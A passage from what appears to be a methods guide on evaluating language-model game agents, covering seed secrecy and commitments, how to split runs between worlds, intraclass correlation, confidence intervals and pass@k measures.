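Even if a language model agent never trains in the game, it can learn about a test world in other ways. Its training data may include a guide to a popular seed, or it may keep notes from an earlier run. Its developers may also adjust its instructions after watching it fail in the test worlds. In *EviCraft*, Yi and colleagues allow general knowledge, such as recipes and the depths at which ores occur, but forbid the model or its software from carrying facts about a test world, such as where its ores are. A tester can inspect notes and instructions for such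 facts, but finding out what a model remembers from training is much harder.

To check whether an agent has memorised the test worlds, developers can run it in new worlds from the same population and see whether its score falls. A more direct check is to move a valuable chest in a copy of a test world. An agent that goes straight to the chest's old position, without having seen it there, has probably memorised the map. Developers also need a separate set of practice worlds so that they can improve the agent without using the test set.

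### Public seeds, hidden seeds and commitments

Publishing the seeds lets anyone rerun the test, look for easy worlds and try a weak agent in them. It also lets developers tune their agents to those worlds. Hiding the seeds makes tuning harder, but then outsiders have to trust the tester's choice of worlds.

Competitions usually keep some of the test hidden. In the NetHack Challenge, the organisers controlled the seeds across more than half a million evaluation games. They also ran the game and the scoring in a separate container from the agent, so a submission could not tamper with either. This was a reasonable precaution, since earlier NetHack bots had often made progress by exploiting bugs and weaknesses in the game.

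Hidden worlds can still leak information through scores. Suppose a team submits many agents, each with a true success rate of 50%, to the same 50 hidden worlds. If their results vary independently, the best of six will score about 59% on average and the best of a hundred about 68%. Driving SMARTS, a self-driving contest described in *NeurIPS 2022 Competition* (2022), withheld its test set and allowed each participant at most six submissions. In the NetHack Challenge, agents first played 512 games per submission, and those that qualified played 4,096 in a second phase, which made it harder for a lucky early score to decide the winner.

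Two Minecraft contests went further. *The MineRL 2020 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors* (2021) describes tests with changed textures and lighting. The contest also relied on varied worlds and spawns to discourage agents that follow a fixed script. In the research track of the next year's contest, according to *MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition* (2022), finalists submitted only their training code, and the organisers trained the agents themselves with seeds the teams had not seen. This prevents a team from submitting an agent that has already memorised the test worlds, but the organisers have to pay for the training.

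A tester can get most of the benefits of both approaches by committing to the seeds in advance and revealing them later. The tool for this is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file that changes completely if anyone alters a single character. The procedure is:

1. Draw the seeds, apply the exclusion rule and save the snapshots.
2. Put the seeds, the rule, the game version, the planned number of runs and the snapshots' hashes in one file. Add a long random password, so that nobody can find the seeds by guessing likely lists and comparing hashes.
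3. Publish the file's hash with a date.
4. Test the agents.
5. Publish the file and the snapshots. Anyone can now calculate the hashes and confirm that nothing has changed.

The plan should also cover the analysis. Keshari does not call the study's analysis plan a preregistration, because researchers record a preregistration before they see any data, and this plan came after some initial results.

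A commitment proves that the tester did not change the worlds after publishing the hash, but the tester could still have inspected a hundred sets and committed to the easiest. Adding a public random number prevents this. The tester publishes the exclusion rule and the hash of a secret password, and names a future lottery draw. After the draw, a published formula combines the password with the winning numbers to produce the seeds. The tester cannot control which seeds come out, and outsiders cannot compute them until the tester reveals the password.

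A laboratory that tests its own agent knows the hidden seeds and could tune the agent to them. To prevent this, it can have an outside group run the test, or it can freeze the agent before the lottery draw that picks the seeds. Freezing the agent first makes secrecy much less important, because the developers can no longer tune it to what they learn about the worlds.

Once the seeds are public, developers can tune later agents to them, so the next test needs a new set. The new worlds may be easier or harder than the old ones. Running at least one earlier agent on both sets helps show whether a higher score comes from a better agent or easier worlds.

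## How many worlds and how many runs in each

A tester has to choose how many worlds to draw and how many times the agent plays each one. Fifty runs could be one run in each of fifty worlds or five runs in each of ten. Yi and colleagues used the second design for *EviCraft*. Both designs require about the same amount of model use, but the first gives a much more precise estimate of how the agent does across the population of worlds.

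### The variance of a score

Suppose a tester draws *W* worlds at random, runs the agent *R* times in each, and reports the average success rate. The standard error is the typical distance between this score and the agent's true average over the population. It is the square root of the score's variance, which builds up in four steps:

1. A single run in world *s* counts as 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Its variance is *p_s*(1 − *p_s*).
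2. The average of *R* independent runs in that world has variance *p_s*(1 − *p_s*)/*R*.
3. The world itself comes from a random draw, which adds the between-world variance, σ_b². This is the variance of *p_s* from one world to another. The average of *p_s*(1 − *p_s*) over all worlds is the within-world variance, σ_w².
4. Averaging over *W* independently drawn worlds divides everything by *W*.

The result is

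variance of the score = σ_b²/*W* + σ_w²/(*WR*).

*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula for coding tests, with programming problems in place of worlds.

For agent B (90% in one world out of ten, 5% in the rest, 13.5% overall), the two variances are

σ_b² = 0.1 × (0.90 − 0.135)² + 0.9 × (0.05 − 0.135)² ≈ 0.0650

σ_w² = 0.1 × 0.90 × 0.10 + 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.95 ≈ 0.0518.

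With ten worlds and five runs in each, the standard error is √(0.0650/10 + 0.0518/50) ≈ 0.087, or 8.7 percentage points. With fifty worlds and one run in each, it is 4.8 points. Other ways of dividing fifty runs give these results:

| Worlds | Runs in each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 4.8 points |
| 25 | 2 | 6.0 points |
| 10 | 5 | 8.7 points |
| 5 | 10 | 11.8 points |
| 1 | 50 | 25.7 points |

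*R* appears only in the second term of the formula, so extra runs in the same worlds leave the first term unchanged. With one run in each of ten worlds, agent B's standard error is 10.8 points. Five runs in each world reduce it to 8.7, and a million would reduce it only to 8.1. To match the 4.8 points of the fifty-world design, a tester would need at least 28 worlds, regardless of the number of runs in each.

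### The intraclass correlation and the design effect

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the total variance that lies between worlds:

ICC = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²).

Agent B's ICC is 0.0650/0.1168, or about 0.56. If every world were equally hard for an agent, its ICC would be 0, and a repeat run in the same world would add as much information as a run in a new one. An agent that always repeats its run exactly, as some do in Procgen, has an ICC of 1, so repeats add no information.

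The design effect turns the ICC into a penalty for reusing worlds. If all *WR* runs took place in different worlds, the variance would be (σ_b² + σ_w²)/(*WR*). Dividing the actual variance by this gives

design effect = 1 + (*R* − 1) × ICC.

With five runs per world, agent B's design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.56 ≈ 3.2. Its fifty runs therefore carry about as much information as fifteen or sixteen runs in separate worlds. Medical researchers have the same problem when they assign whole clinics to a treatment, because patients at one clinic tend to resemble each other. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* (Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge, 2015) gives the standard correction, which is to multiply the number of patients an ordinary trial would need by the design effect.

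Real agents can have ICCs as high as agent B's. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) measured ICCs from 0.30 to 0.77 for different models on GAIA, a set of tasks for agents, and from 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, which tests reasoning and retrieval. These figures describe differences between tasks, and Minecraft worlds may not behave the same way, but they give an idea of how large the effect could be. In *EviCraft*, Kimi K3.1 Pro reached the diamond in 72% of its fifty sight-limited runs. If those runs are treated as independent, the standard error is 6.3 points. If the 72% is supposed to describe Minecraft worlds in general, an ICC in the GAIA range would raise the standard error to between 9 and 13 points.

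If the 72% describes only those ten worlds, the between-world term disappears, because the tester has already tested every world in question. The variance is then just σ_w²/(*WR*). For agent B, this gives three possible standard errors for the same ten worlds and fifty runs:

| Calculation | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Success rate in these ten worlds only | 3.2 points |
| All fifty runs treated as independent | 4.8 points |
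| Success rate in the whole population | 8.7 points |

The middle figure is the easiest to calculate, but it is wrong for both purposes. Zhou and colleagues found the same with real data, in which each model attempted 99 programming problems five times each. For a typical model, the interval from pooling all the runs was about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for those 99.

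### What repeats are for

If new worlds require no extra resources, one run in each is always the most precise design, but it cannot show whether an agent's success depends on the world. Agent A has a 13.5% chance of success in every world, while agent B's chance varies between worlds but averages 13.5%. With one run in each randomly drawn world, every run by either agent has a 13.5% chance of success, so we can't distinguish the agents however many worlds we use.

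A second run in each world distinguishes agent A, which has a 13.5% chance of success in every world, from agent B, which has a 90% chance in a tenth of worlds and a 5% chance in the rest. Agent A succeeds twice in 0.135² = 1.8% of worlds, and agent B does so in 0.1 × 0.90² + 0.9 × 0.05² = 8.3%. In fifty worlds, a tester would expect about one double success from agent A and four from agent B. The expected share of double successes minus the square of the average success rate equals the variance in success rate between worlds.

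Repeats are also necessary for finding out which particular worlds are easy. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) uses the ICC to calculate the reliability of an average of *n* runs, meaning the share of its variance that reflects real differences:

reliability = *n* × ICC / (1 + (*n* − 1) × ICC).

The paper applies this to different configurations of an agent, but it works equally well for worlds. For agent B, reliability is 0.56 with one run per world, 0.72 with two and 0.86 with five. A tester who labels worlds as easy after a single run will therefore mislabel many of them.

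For questions about a fixed set of tasks, *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a method that divides a fixed budget between new tasks and repeats. The method gives a narrower interval when repeated runs of the same task rarely disagree.

### When a new world costs extra

Opening a world can cost money before the agent takes a step. Someone may have to generate the surrounding terrain, check the spawn against the exclusion rule and save a snapshot. If opening a world costs *c_world* and each run costs *c_run*, the whole test costs *W*(*c_world* + *R* × *c_run*). For a fixed budget, this determines how many worlds the tester can afford at each value of *R*. Substituting that number into the variance formula leaves two terms that depend on *R*. One grows with *R*, because more runs per world mean fewer worlds. The other shrinks, because each world's cost is spread over more runs.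 Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens at

best *R* = √( (*c_world* / *c_run*) × (σ_w² / σ_b²) ).

Suppose a tester has $3,000 to spend on agent B, each world costs $40 to prepare and each run costs $10. The best *R* is √(4 × 0.0518/0.0650) ≈ 1.8, so the tester should make two runs in each world. The alternatives compare as follows:

| Runs per world | Cost per world | Worlds | Standard error |
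|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 | 60 | 4.4 points |
| 2 | $60 | 50 | 4.3 points |
| 3 | $70 | 42 | 4.4 points |
| 5 | $90 | 33 | 4.8 points |
| 10 | $140 | 21 | 5.8 points |

One, two and three runs per world give almost the same precision, so a tester can make two or three and learn how much the worlds differ. Medical studies show a similar pattern. In a worked example from *Employing multiple synchronous outcome samples per subject to improve study efficiency*, recruiting a person costs 60 units and each measurement costs 10. The formula gives 3.74 measurements per person. The study would cost 8,400 units with four measurements per person, 8,640 with three and 12,180 with one.

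When runs are expensive, repeating them in the same world is less worthwhile. The Gemini 4 team's Minecraft run cost about $520 in model use. At that price, with $40 to prepare a world and variances like agent B's, the formula gives a best *R* of about 0.25. Since *R* must be at least 1, the best choice is one run per world. A repeat would cost almost as much as a run in a new world and contribute less.

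For the programming problems that Zhou and colleagues studied, five runs per problem would be the best choice only if adding a problem cost about 88 times as much as one attempt at it. The ICC was high, with a median of 0.74. Repeats rarely added information because, on average, the models either passed all five attempts or failed all five on 80% of problems. Even unlimited repeats would have narrowed the interval for a typical model by only 14%. These models wrote each program in a single reply at a low temperature. Repeats may help more for an agent that takes thousands of steps in a game, because its runs have more chances to diverge.

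### What three large studies measured

Three studies from 2026 ran the same tests many times, but their results measure different kinds of variance.

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Anchor-and-Harvest Curriculum*, tested agents in Craftax, an extended version of Crafter with several dungeon floors. Their method chooses practice tasks for an agent as it learns. They trained three copies with different training seeds, then ran each copy ten times in the same 1,024 worlds. The score was the total reward per run, out of a maximum of 226:

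| Trained copy | Average score | Standard error from worlds and runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.94 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 47.10 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 46.05 | 0.20 |

The standard deviation between the three copies was 0.57, about three times the standard error for any one copy. Zhu and colleagues conclude that training seeds account for most of the uncertainty. Further runs would measure these three copies more precisely but would barely help predict how a fourth would turn out.

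That conclusion depends on the number of worlds. A standard error of 0.19 over 1,024 worlds means that the ten-run averages varied from world to world with a standard deviation of about 6 points (0.19 × √1,024). With only ten of those worlds, the standard error would have been about 1.9, more than three times the spread between copies. It would have taken about 114 worlds to bring the standard error down to that spread, and with fewer, the choice of worlds would have affected the score more than the choice of copy.

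The training seed could affect individual skills far more than it affected the total score. Zhu and colleagues later trained three more copies with the same code. One defeated a gnome warrior, an enemy on a lower floor, in 25% of its runs, and the other two in 2% and 0%. Someone who trained only one copy could have concluded either that the method teaches this skill or that it doesn't. This problem doesn't arise for a tester who evaluates one finished model and makes claims only about that model.

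The ten repeats also show how much luck affected the results within each world. The first three copies defeated a warrior in 18% to 22% of runs. None did so in all ten runs of any world, and each had mixed results in at least 756 of the 1,024 worlds. The worlds also differed in difficulty. If they had been equally hard, each copy would have failed all ten runs in roughly 90 to 150 worlds, but each did so in 224 to 268.

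*OpenKAGE* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) ran every test in a single Minecraft world, seed 7. Groups of three language model agents shared what they learned while each played in its own copy of the world for 30 game days. Each combination of model and method had ten runs, all with the same spawn point and instructions. The runs varied in the model's sampling, the random choice of which stored knowledge to retrieve, and game events such as where monsters appeared.

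The results still differed widely:

- With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the average number of deaths per agent ranged from 9.7 in one run to 26.0 in another. With GLM-5.3, the range was 9.7 to 53.0.
- With hy4-preview, at least one agent obtained diamond tools in seven of the ten runs. In the other three, the whole group got no further than iron.
- With DeepSeek, the group obtained obsidian in four runs and entered the Nether in three.

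All of this is within-world variance. The ten DeepSeek runs average 16.2 deaths per agent, with a standard error of about 2, but those figures apply only to seed 7. One world is not enough to estimate σ_b², and Yuan and colleagues list the single seed among their limitations. They also treat each run, rather than each agent, as one observation. The three agents in a group share their knowledge, so thirty agents in ten runs do not provide thirty independent results. Similarly, fifty runs in ten worlds do not provide fifty independent results.

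*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* covers 60,000 attempts at coding tasks, with twelve combinations of model, agent software and temperature each attempting the same 500 tasks ten times. Across the ten passes, each combination's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the standard deviation of its scores was 0.7 to 1.8 points. At the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a real improvement of 2 points would take about nine passes through the benchmark for each agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement would take 36.

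Every pass used the same tasks, so these figures exclude variation from the choice of tasks. One agent in the study, DeepSWE-preview with the R2E-Gym software, solved 34.4% of tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between passes. If each pass had used a fresh random set of 500 tasks, the standard deviation would have been √(0.344 × 0.656/500), or 2.1 points. Squaring the two standard deviations to compare variances suggests that roughly half the variance lay within tasks and half between them, although ten passes give only a rough estimate.

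The same agent's results over five attempts also fall between the two extremes:

| | All tasks equally hard | DeepSWE-preview | Each task always solved or never solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved at least once in five attempts | 87.9% | 52.9% | 34.4% |
| Solved in all five attempts | 0.5% | 15.5% | 34.4% |

### A pilot to set the two numbers

No fixed number of worlds suits every test. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) examined how small a part of a benchmark would still support most of the comparisons between agents that the full benchmark supports. The answer was 15% of the tasks in AppWorld and 90% in SWE-bench Verified. For SWE-bench Lite, even 95% was not enough. A tester therefore needs to measure the variances for the agent and game in question, and can do so with a small pilot:

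1. Draw about 20 worlds at random from the population and run the agent three times in each.

2. Calculate the success rate in each world, *p̂*. Estimate σ_w² as the average of *p̂*(1 − *p̂*) × *R*/(*R* − 1). The last factor corrects for the small number of runs.

3. Calculate the sample variance of the 20 success rates. This includes some luck from within the worlds, so subtract σ_w²/*R* to get σ_b². If the answer is negative, use zero.

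4. Put both variances and the two costs into the cost rule, and round the result to a whole number of at least one. This is *R*. Choose two if the cost rule gives one but the report has to say how much the worlds differ.

5. Choose the largest acceptable standard error, SE, and calculate *W* = (σ_b² + σ_w²/*R*)/SE², rounding up.

Suppose the agent fails all three runs in 14 worlds, succeeds once in three worlds, twice in one world and three times in two. That is 11 successes in 60 runs, or 18%. Four worlds have mixed results, each with a sample variance of 1/3 × 2/3 × 3/2 = 1/3. Averaging over all 20 worlds gives σ_w² = (4 × 1/3)/20 ≈ 0.067. The sample variance of the worlds' success rates is 0.111, so σ_b² is about 0.111 − 0.067/3 ≈ 0.089, and the ICC is 0.57.

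At the earlier prices of $40 per world and $10 per run, the best *R* is √(4 × 0.067/0.089) ≈ 1.7, which rounds to two runs per world. A standard error of 5 points then requires (0.089 + 0.067/2)/0.05² ≈ 49 worlds and costs $2,940. With one run per world, it would require 63 worlds and cost $3,150.

Adding worlds to the pilot usually improves it more than adding runs. Zhou and colleagues estimated the ICC from pilots on half of their problems and compared it with the ICC of the other half. With two or three runs per problem, the average error was 0.09 to 0.11. With all five runs, it was still 0.08, because the two halves contained different problems.

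The main danger is that a pilot will miss rare easy worlds. A pilot of 20 worlds has a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of including none of agent B's easy worlds. The agent would then seem to succeed about 5% of the time everywhere, and the estimated between-world variance would be close to zero. From these results, a tester would calculate that 19 worlds with one run each were enough for a standard error of 5 points, when the true figure would be 7.8. The cost rule would also fail, because dividing by a variance near zero gives a very large *R*. To guard against these errors, the tester can cap *R* at about three and compare *W* with the worst case. The variance of an average pass-or-fail score over *W* worlds is at most 0.25/*W*, so 100 randomly drawn worlds guarantee a standard error of 5 points or less, regardless of the pilot results.

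The tester can keep the data from the pilot runs. When no good estimate of the ICC exists, Rutterford and colleagues suggest an internal pilot, in which the first part of the trial sets the size of the rest and its data stay in the final analysis. For an agent test, the tester should include the rule for setting *W* and *R* in the plan recorded before the first run.

*SafeLLM4SE* (Ortin, 2026) checks precision after every run and keeps sampling until the interval is narrow enough or the budget runs out. It repeats the same prompt each time, which suits a question about that prompt. Repeating one Minecraft world would produce a very narrow interval for that world alone, so a tester who wants the success rate across the population of worlds should draw a new world at each step.

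## Reporting a success rate and its uncertainty

Suppose a tester drew ten worlds at random, ran an agent five times in each, and counted 13 successes in the 50 runs. The success rate is 26%, but readers also need to know how much the rate varies between worlds and how far 26% might be from the agent's success rate in new worlds.

### Results world by world

The simplest display gives each world its own row, with a filled dot for each success:

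| World | Runs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | ●●●●● | 100% |
| B | ●●●●○ | 80% |
| C | ●●○○○ | 40% |
| D | ●○○○○ | 20% |
| E | ●○○○○ | 20% |
| F, G, H, I and J | ○○○○○ in each | 0% |

Nine of the 13 successes came from two worlds. Random variation between runs in the same world is unlikely to explain this clustering. If the agent had a 26% chance of success in every world, the chance of two or more worlds having at least four successes each would be about 1%.

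The headline figure should be the average of the ten world rates. Here that equals the pooled rate of 13/50, or 26%, because every world had five runs. If the tester had run world A 25 times and the agent had won every time, the pooled rate would have risen to 33/70, or 47%, with no change in the agent. The average of the world rates would still be 26%.

The report should also give the spread across worlds. The standard deviation of the ten measured rates is 37 percentage points, but some of that comes from luck within worlds. Subtracting this part, as in the pilot calculation, leaves 34 points and gives an ICC of 0.56.

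A "±" can mislead readers if the report doesn't say what varied. Fernandes, Fehring and colleagues (2026), in *Environment-Grounded Automated Prompt Optimization for LLM Game Agents*, tested agents in BabyAI, a set of small generated grid worlds. Each agent played the same 20 worlds once with each of six sampling seeds, and the ± is the standard deviation of the six scores. On the task of opening a door, one agent had these results with two different prompts:

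| Prompt | The six scores | Reported result | Rough standard error for new worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided | 60, 55, 55, 55, 50, 50 | 54% ± 3% | 11 points |
| Plain | 30, 65, 50, 50, 35, 65 | 49% ± 13% | 5 points |

The last column comes from comparing the six scores with what chance alone would produce. If all 20 worlds were equally hard, the scores would have a standard deviation of about 11 points. The guided prompt's scores varied much less, which suggests that the agent nearly always succeeded in some worlds and nearly always failed in others, perhaps partly because some doors are locked and need a key. If so, the result depends heavily on which worlds were chosen, and the ± doesn't include this uncertainty. Six scores allow only a rough estimate, but the result with the smaller ± may well be the less reliable predictor of performance in new worlds.

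### Five intervals for one dataset

A 95% interval should show how far the 26% might be from the agent's average over all the worlds in the population. Five calculations from the same 50 runs give quite different answers:

| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Exact binomial, treating all 50 runs as independent | 15% to 40% |
| World bootstrap | 6% to 50% |
| Clustered standard error | 0% to 52% |
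| Clustered standard error, on the log-odds scale | 8% to 58% |
| Beta-binomial model | 10% to 52% |

The **exact binomial** interval runs from the success rate at which 13 or more successes in 50 runs would have a 2.5% chance to the rate at which 13 or fewer would have a 2.5% chance. It is the right interval when every run has its own randomly drawn world. Here it is much too narrow because the agent played each world five times.

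**World bootstrap.** This method imitates drawing a new set of worlds:

1. Calculate the success rate in each world.
2. Draw ten worlds from the ten in the test, putting each one back before the next draw. Some worlds will appear twice or more and others not at all.
3. Average the rates of the worlds drawn.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 10,000 times.
5. Sort the averages and cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%.

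World A is missing from about 35% of the resamples, which accounts for the possibility that the tester might never have drawn it. Yi and colleagues use this bootstrap, averaging the five runs in each world before resampling.

With few worlds, the bootstrap tends to give an interval that is too narrow. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that ten worlds is few for this method, and back up their comparisons with a second test. Resampling also cannot produce a kind of world that the test never included, which is a harder problem to fix. If a ten-world test of agent B happens to include no easy world, the interval usually ends below the true average of 13.5%. This alone would make a nominal 95% interval miss the true rate in about a quarter of ten-world tests. The other methods can't account for missing kinds of world either. The only remedies are to draw more worlds, or to deliberately include the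 rare kinds and reweight.

**Clustered standard error.** This method adds up the surprises within each world before squaring them, so that runs in the same world don't count as separate evidence:

1. For each world, subtract the expected number of successes from the actual number. With an average of 26%, a world with five runs has 1.3 expected successes, so world A gets 5 − 1.3 = 3.7 and world F gets −1.3.
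2. Square these ten differences and add them up, which gives 30.1.
3. Take the square root and divide by the total number of runs: √30.1 / 50 = 0.110.
4. Multiply by √(*W*/(*W* − 1)). With ten worlds, this gives 0.116, or 11.6 points.

Treating the runs as independent would give a standard error of only 6.2 points. When every world has the same number of runs, the standard error clustered by world is the standard deviation of the worlds' success rates divided by √*W*, where *W* is the number of worlds.

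The tester multiplies the standard error by 2.26, the value from the *t* distribution for ten worlds, to get the interval. The usual 1.96 is meant for many worlds and would make the interval too narrow. The interval runs from −0.2% to 52%, and the table shows the impossible lower end as zero. It is better to calculate the interval for the log odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), and convert the ends back to percentages, which keeps them between 0% and 100%.

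**Beta-binomial model.** This model describes how the per-world success rates vary. It assumes that they follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The average rate is α/(α + β), and the ICC is 1/(α + β + 1). The chance of *k* successes in *n* runs in a random world is

C(*n*, *k*) × B(*k* + α, *n* − *k* + β) / B(α, β),

where B is the beta function, available in any statistics package. A computer finds the α and β that make the ten observed counts most probable. Here they are about 0.26 and 0.70, for an average of 27% and an ICC of 0.51. To get the interval, the program tries other averages, finds the best-fitting ICC for each, and keeps every average whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the best.

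Both parameters are below 1, so the fitted curve is U-shaped and puts most worlds' success rates near 0% or 100%, which suits these data. The interval still depends on the assumed shape, and ten worlds are too few to check it.

A mixed model does a similar job on the log-odds scale, giving every world the same baseline plus its own random shift drawn from a bell curve. It is the most useful choice when worlds have unequal numbers of runs, or when the tester wants to include features such as the distance to iron. Its baseline is easy to misread, though, because it describes a typical world rather than the average over worlds. With a baseline log odds of −2 and shifts with a standard deviation of 2, the success rate is 12% in the middle world but averages 22% over all worlds, and the average is the figure to report.

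The log-odds or beta-binomial interval is safer with about ten worlds. With fifty or more, the world bootstrap is easier to explain and usually gives a similar interval.

Sometimes the unit to resample is a group of runs rather than a world. In *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors*, a language model writes a program that predicts how a game works, and an agent uses the program to plan. Most of the experiments have ten groups of three runs, so the researchers average each group and bootstrap the ten averages. This is sensible for their stacking game, Block, because in two of the ten groups the agent used a faulty program in all three runs and scored zero every time. Treating those six failures as independent would count each faulty program three times. For another game, MineSweeper, the paper nevertheless calculates its intervals over all 30 runs.

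### When every run has the same result

The bootstrap breaks down if all the runs succeed or all fail. Every world then has the same rate, so every resample has the same average and the interval has no width. In Yi and colleagues' loaded-world condition, Kimi K3.1 Pro found a diamond within 40,000 ticks of making an iron pickaxe in all 50 runs. The bootstrap interval is 100% to 100%, which the researchers attribute to this breakdown.

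The clustered standard error is also zero in this case, and the beta-binomial model has no variation from which to estimate an ICC. A simple alternative treats each world as a single trial:

1. Count a world as a pass only if every run in it succeeded. Kimi passed in ten worlds out of ten.
2. Calculate the exact binomial interval for that count. The lower end is 0.025 to the power 1/10, or 69%.

So the interval is 69% to 100%. Strictly, it covers the share of worlds in which all five runs would succeed. The agent's average success rate is at least as high as that share, so 69% is also a safe lower limit for the average. The interval assumes that the ten worlds are a random sample of the population. Treating the 50 runs as independent would raise the lower limit to 93%, which is too optimistic if some kinds of world are harder than others.

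If every run fails, the tester can count the worlds with any success and use the upper end instead.

*Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* uses bootstrap intervals instead of normal-theory intervals because many of its results are close to 0 or 1, where the normal approximation can be misleading.

That is a fair reason, since a bootstrap interval never goes below 0% or above 100%. But if every run fails or every run succeeds, the interval shrinks to a single point and no longer reflects the uncertainty in the success rate.

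### One success in three runs

Researchers often run expensive agents only a few times. In *Voyager*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) described an early Minecraft agent that used GPT-4 to choose its own tasks and write programs to carry them out. They ran it three times, with up to 160 rounds of prompting per run, and it made a diamond tool in one run.

The ends of the exact 95% interval come from two equations. At the lower end, one or more successes in three runs would have a 2.5% chance:

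1 − (1 − *p*)³ = 0.025, so *p* = 0.8%.

At the upper end, one success or none would have a 2.5% chance:

(1 − *p*)³ + 3*p*(1 − *p*)² = 0.025, so *p* = 90.6%.

The result therefore fits almost any success rate from about 1% to 91%. The textbook formula, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, gives −20% to 87% and should not be used for counts this small. The same observed rate means much more with more runs, provided that each run has its own world:

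| Result | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 1% to 91% |
| 10 of 30 | 17% to 53% |
| 100 of 300 | 28% to 39% |

Wang and colleagues correctly report that Voyager was the only agent they tested to reach the diamond level. The three competing agents each failed all three attempts, but an agent with a 71% success rate would fail three times in a row 2.5% of the time.

Voyager reports that its agent took 102 rounds of prompting to make a diamond tool. That number can only describe the one successful run out of three, because the other two reached the limit of 160 rounds without making one. Averaging over successes alone makes an agent look faster than it is. A clearer wording would be "1 of 3 runs succeeded, after 102 rounds; the other two stopped at 160".

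In another test, the researchers put Voyager in a new world with an empty inventory, let it keep the programs it had already written, and asked it for a diamond pickaxe. It succeeded in all three runs, which gives an interval of 29% to 100%. This doesn't conflict with the earlier result of one in three, because Voyager's overall goal in that test was to discover as many different things as possible, so the result partly reflects how soon it got round to diamonds.

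### Summaries that resist outliers

Many agent tests produce scores instead of passes and failures, and a few very high scores can dominate an average. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) studied this problem on 26 Atari games. They trained each of five algorithms 100 times per game, then drew smaller samples of those runs to see what a researcher with only a few training runs would have reported.

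Researchers on this benchmark usually compared the median of the 26 game averages. A single huge score doesn't distort the median, but Agarwal and colleagues found it so variable that reliable comparisons would need about 50 to 100 training runs. It was also biased when there were few runs. For one algorithm, the expected median with five runs differed from the median with 100 by 0.03, more than a third of that algorithm's average lead over a competitor. An algorithm can also score zero on nearly half the games without changing its median.

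They recommend two alternatives:

- The interquartile mean discards the lowest quarter and the highest quarter of all the runs, and averages the rest. It resists outliers as the median does, but uses more of the data and so varies less.
- A performance profile shows, for every possible score τ, the share of runs that scored above τ. Readers can see the whole distribution, including its extremes.

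These tools suit NetHack, where a few games can end with scores many times the typical one. They work badly for pass-or-fail results when successes are rare. For the ten-world example, they give:

| Summary | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean | 26% |
| Median of the ten world rates | 10% |
| Interquartile mean of the 50 runs | 4% |
| Worlds with a success rate above 0% | 5 of 10 |
| Worlds with a success rate above 50% | 2 of 10 |

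To get the interquartile mean, the tester sorts the runs by score and drops 12 from each end. This removes 12 of the 13 successes, leaving one among 26 runs. If fewer than a quarter of runs succeed, the interquartile mean is zero, so agent B would get the same score as an agent that can't do the task at all. An agent that fails disastrously in a fifth of its runs would score 100%. Agarwal and colleagues object that the median ignores a large part of the results, but the same objection applies here to the interquartile mean, which they propose as its replacement.

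The mean is fragile because five of the 13 successes came from world A, but trimming the data would hide that dependence. A profile of the success rates by world, like the last two rows of the table, keeps the rare successes and shows how few worlds they came from. With only five runs per world, the profile somewhat exaggerates the true spread between worlds.

Agarwal and colleagues calculate intervals with a stratified bootstrap, which resamples the runs for each game separately and leaves the set of games unchanged. This makes sense for a fixed list of Atari games. If we applied it to the ten worlds, the interval would cover only those ten, and the standard error would be about 4 points instead of nearly 12. They also found that bootstrap intervals were too narrow with only three runs per game.

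### Repeated attempts: pass@k and pass^k

Pass@*k* measures how often an agent succeeds at least once in *k* attempts, which is useful to someone who can retry a failed task. Pass^*k* measures how often all *k* attempts succeed, which is useful to someone who needs the agent to work every time. Both equal the ordinary success rate when *k* is 1.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* gives formulas for estimating both from repeated runs. If the agent succeeded in *c* of *m* runs in a world, then for that world

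pass@*k* = 1 − C(*m* − *c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)

pass^*k* = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*),

and the final figures are averages over all the worlds. Each formula looks at every way of choosing *k* of the *m* runs. The fraction in the first is the share of choices with no success, and the second is the share with nothing but successes. *k* therefore can't be larger than *m*.

In world B, for example, the agent succeeded in four of five runs. There are ten ways to choose three of the five runs, and four of them contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 40%. Cubing the measured rate would give 0.8³, or 51%, which is too high on average. For all ten worlds, the results are:

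| | From the runs in each world | From the 26% average alone |
|---|---|---|
| pass@3 | 41% | 59% |
| pass^3 | 14% | 2% |

The right-hand column assumes that every world is equally hard, so it overstates the benefit of retries and understates the chance of an unbroken streak.

A streak in one world is therefore weak evidence of general reliability. If agent B plays one randomly chosen world three times, its chance of three successes is

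0.1 × 0.90³ + 0.9 × 0.05³ ≈ 0.073, or 7.3%.

Cubing the 13.5% average success rate gives a 0.25% chance of three successes in a row, about thirty times lower than the actual chance when all three runs use the same world. Almost all such same-world streaks (99.8%) happen in easy worlds. If each run uses a separately drawn world, the chance of three successes is 0.25%, so a streak across different worlds is much stronger evidence of capability.

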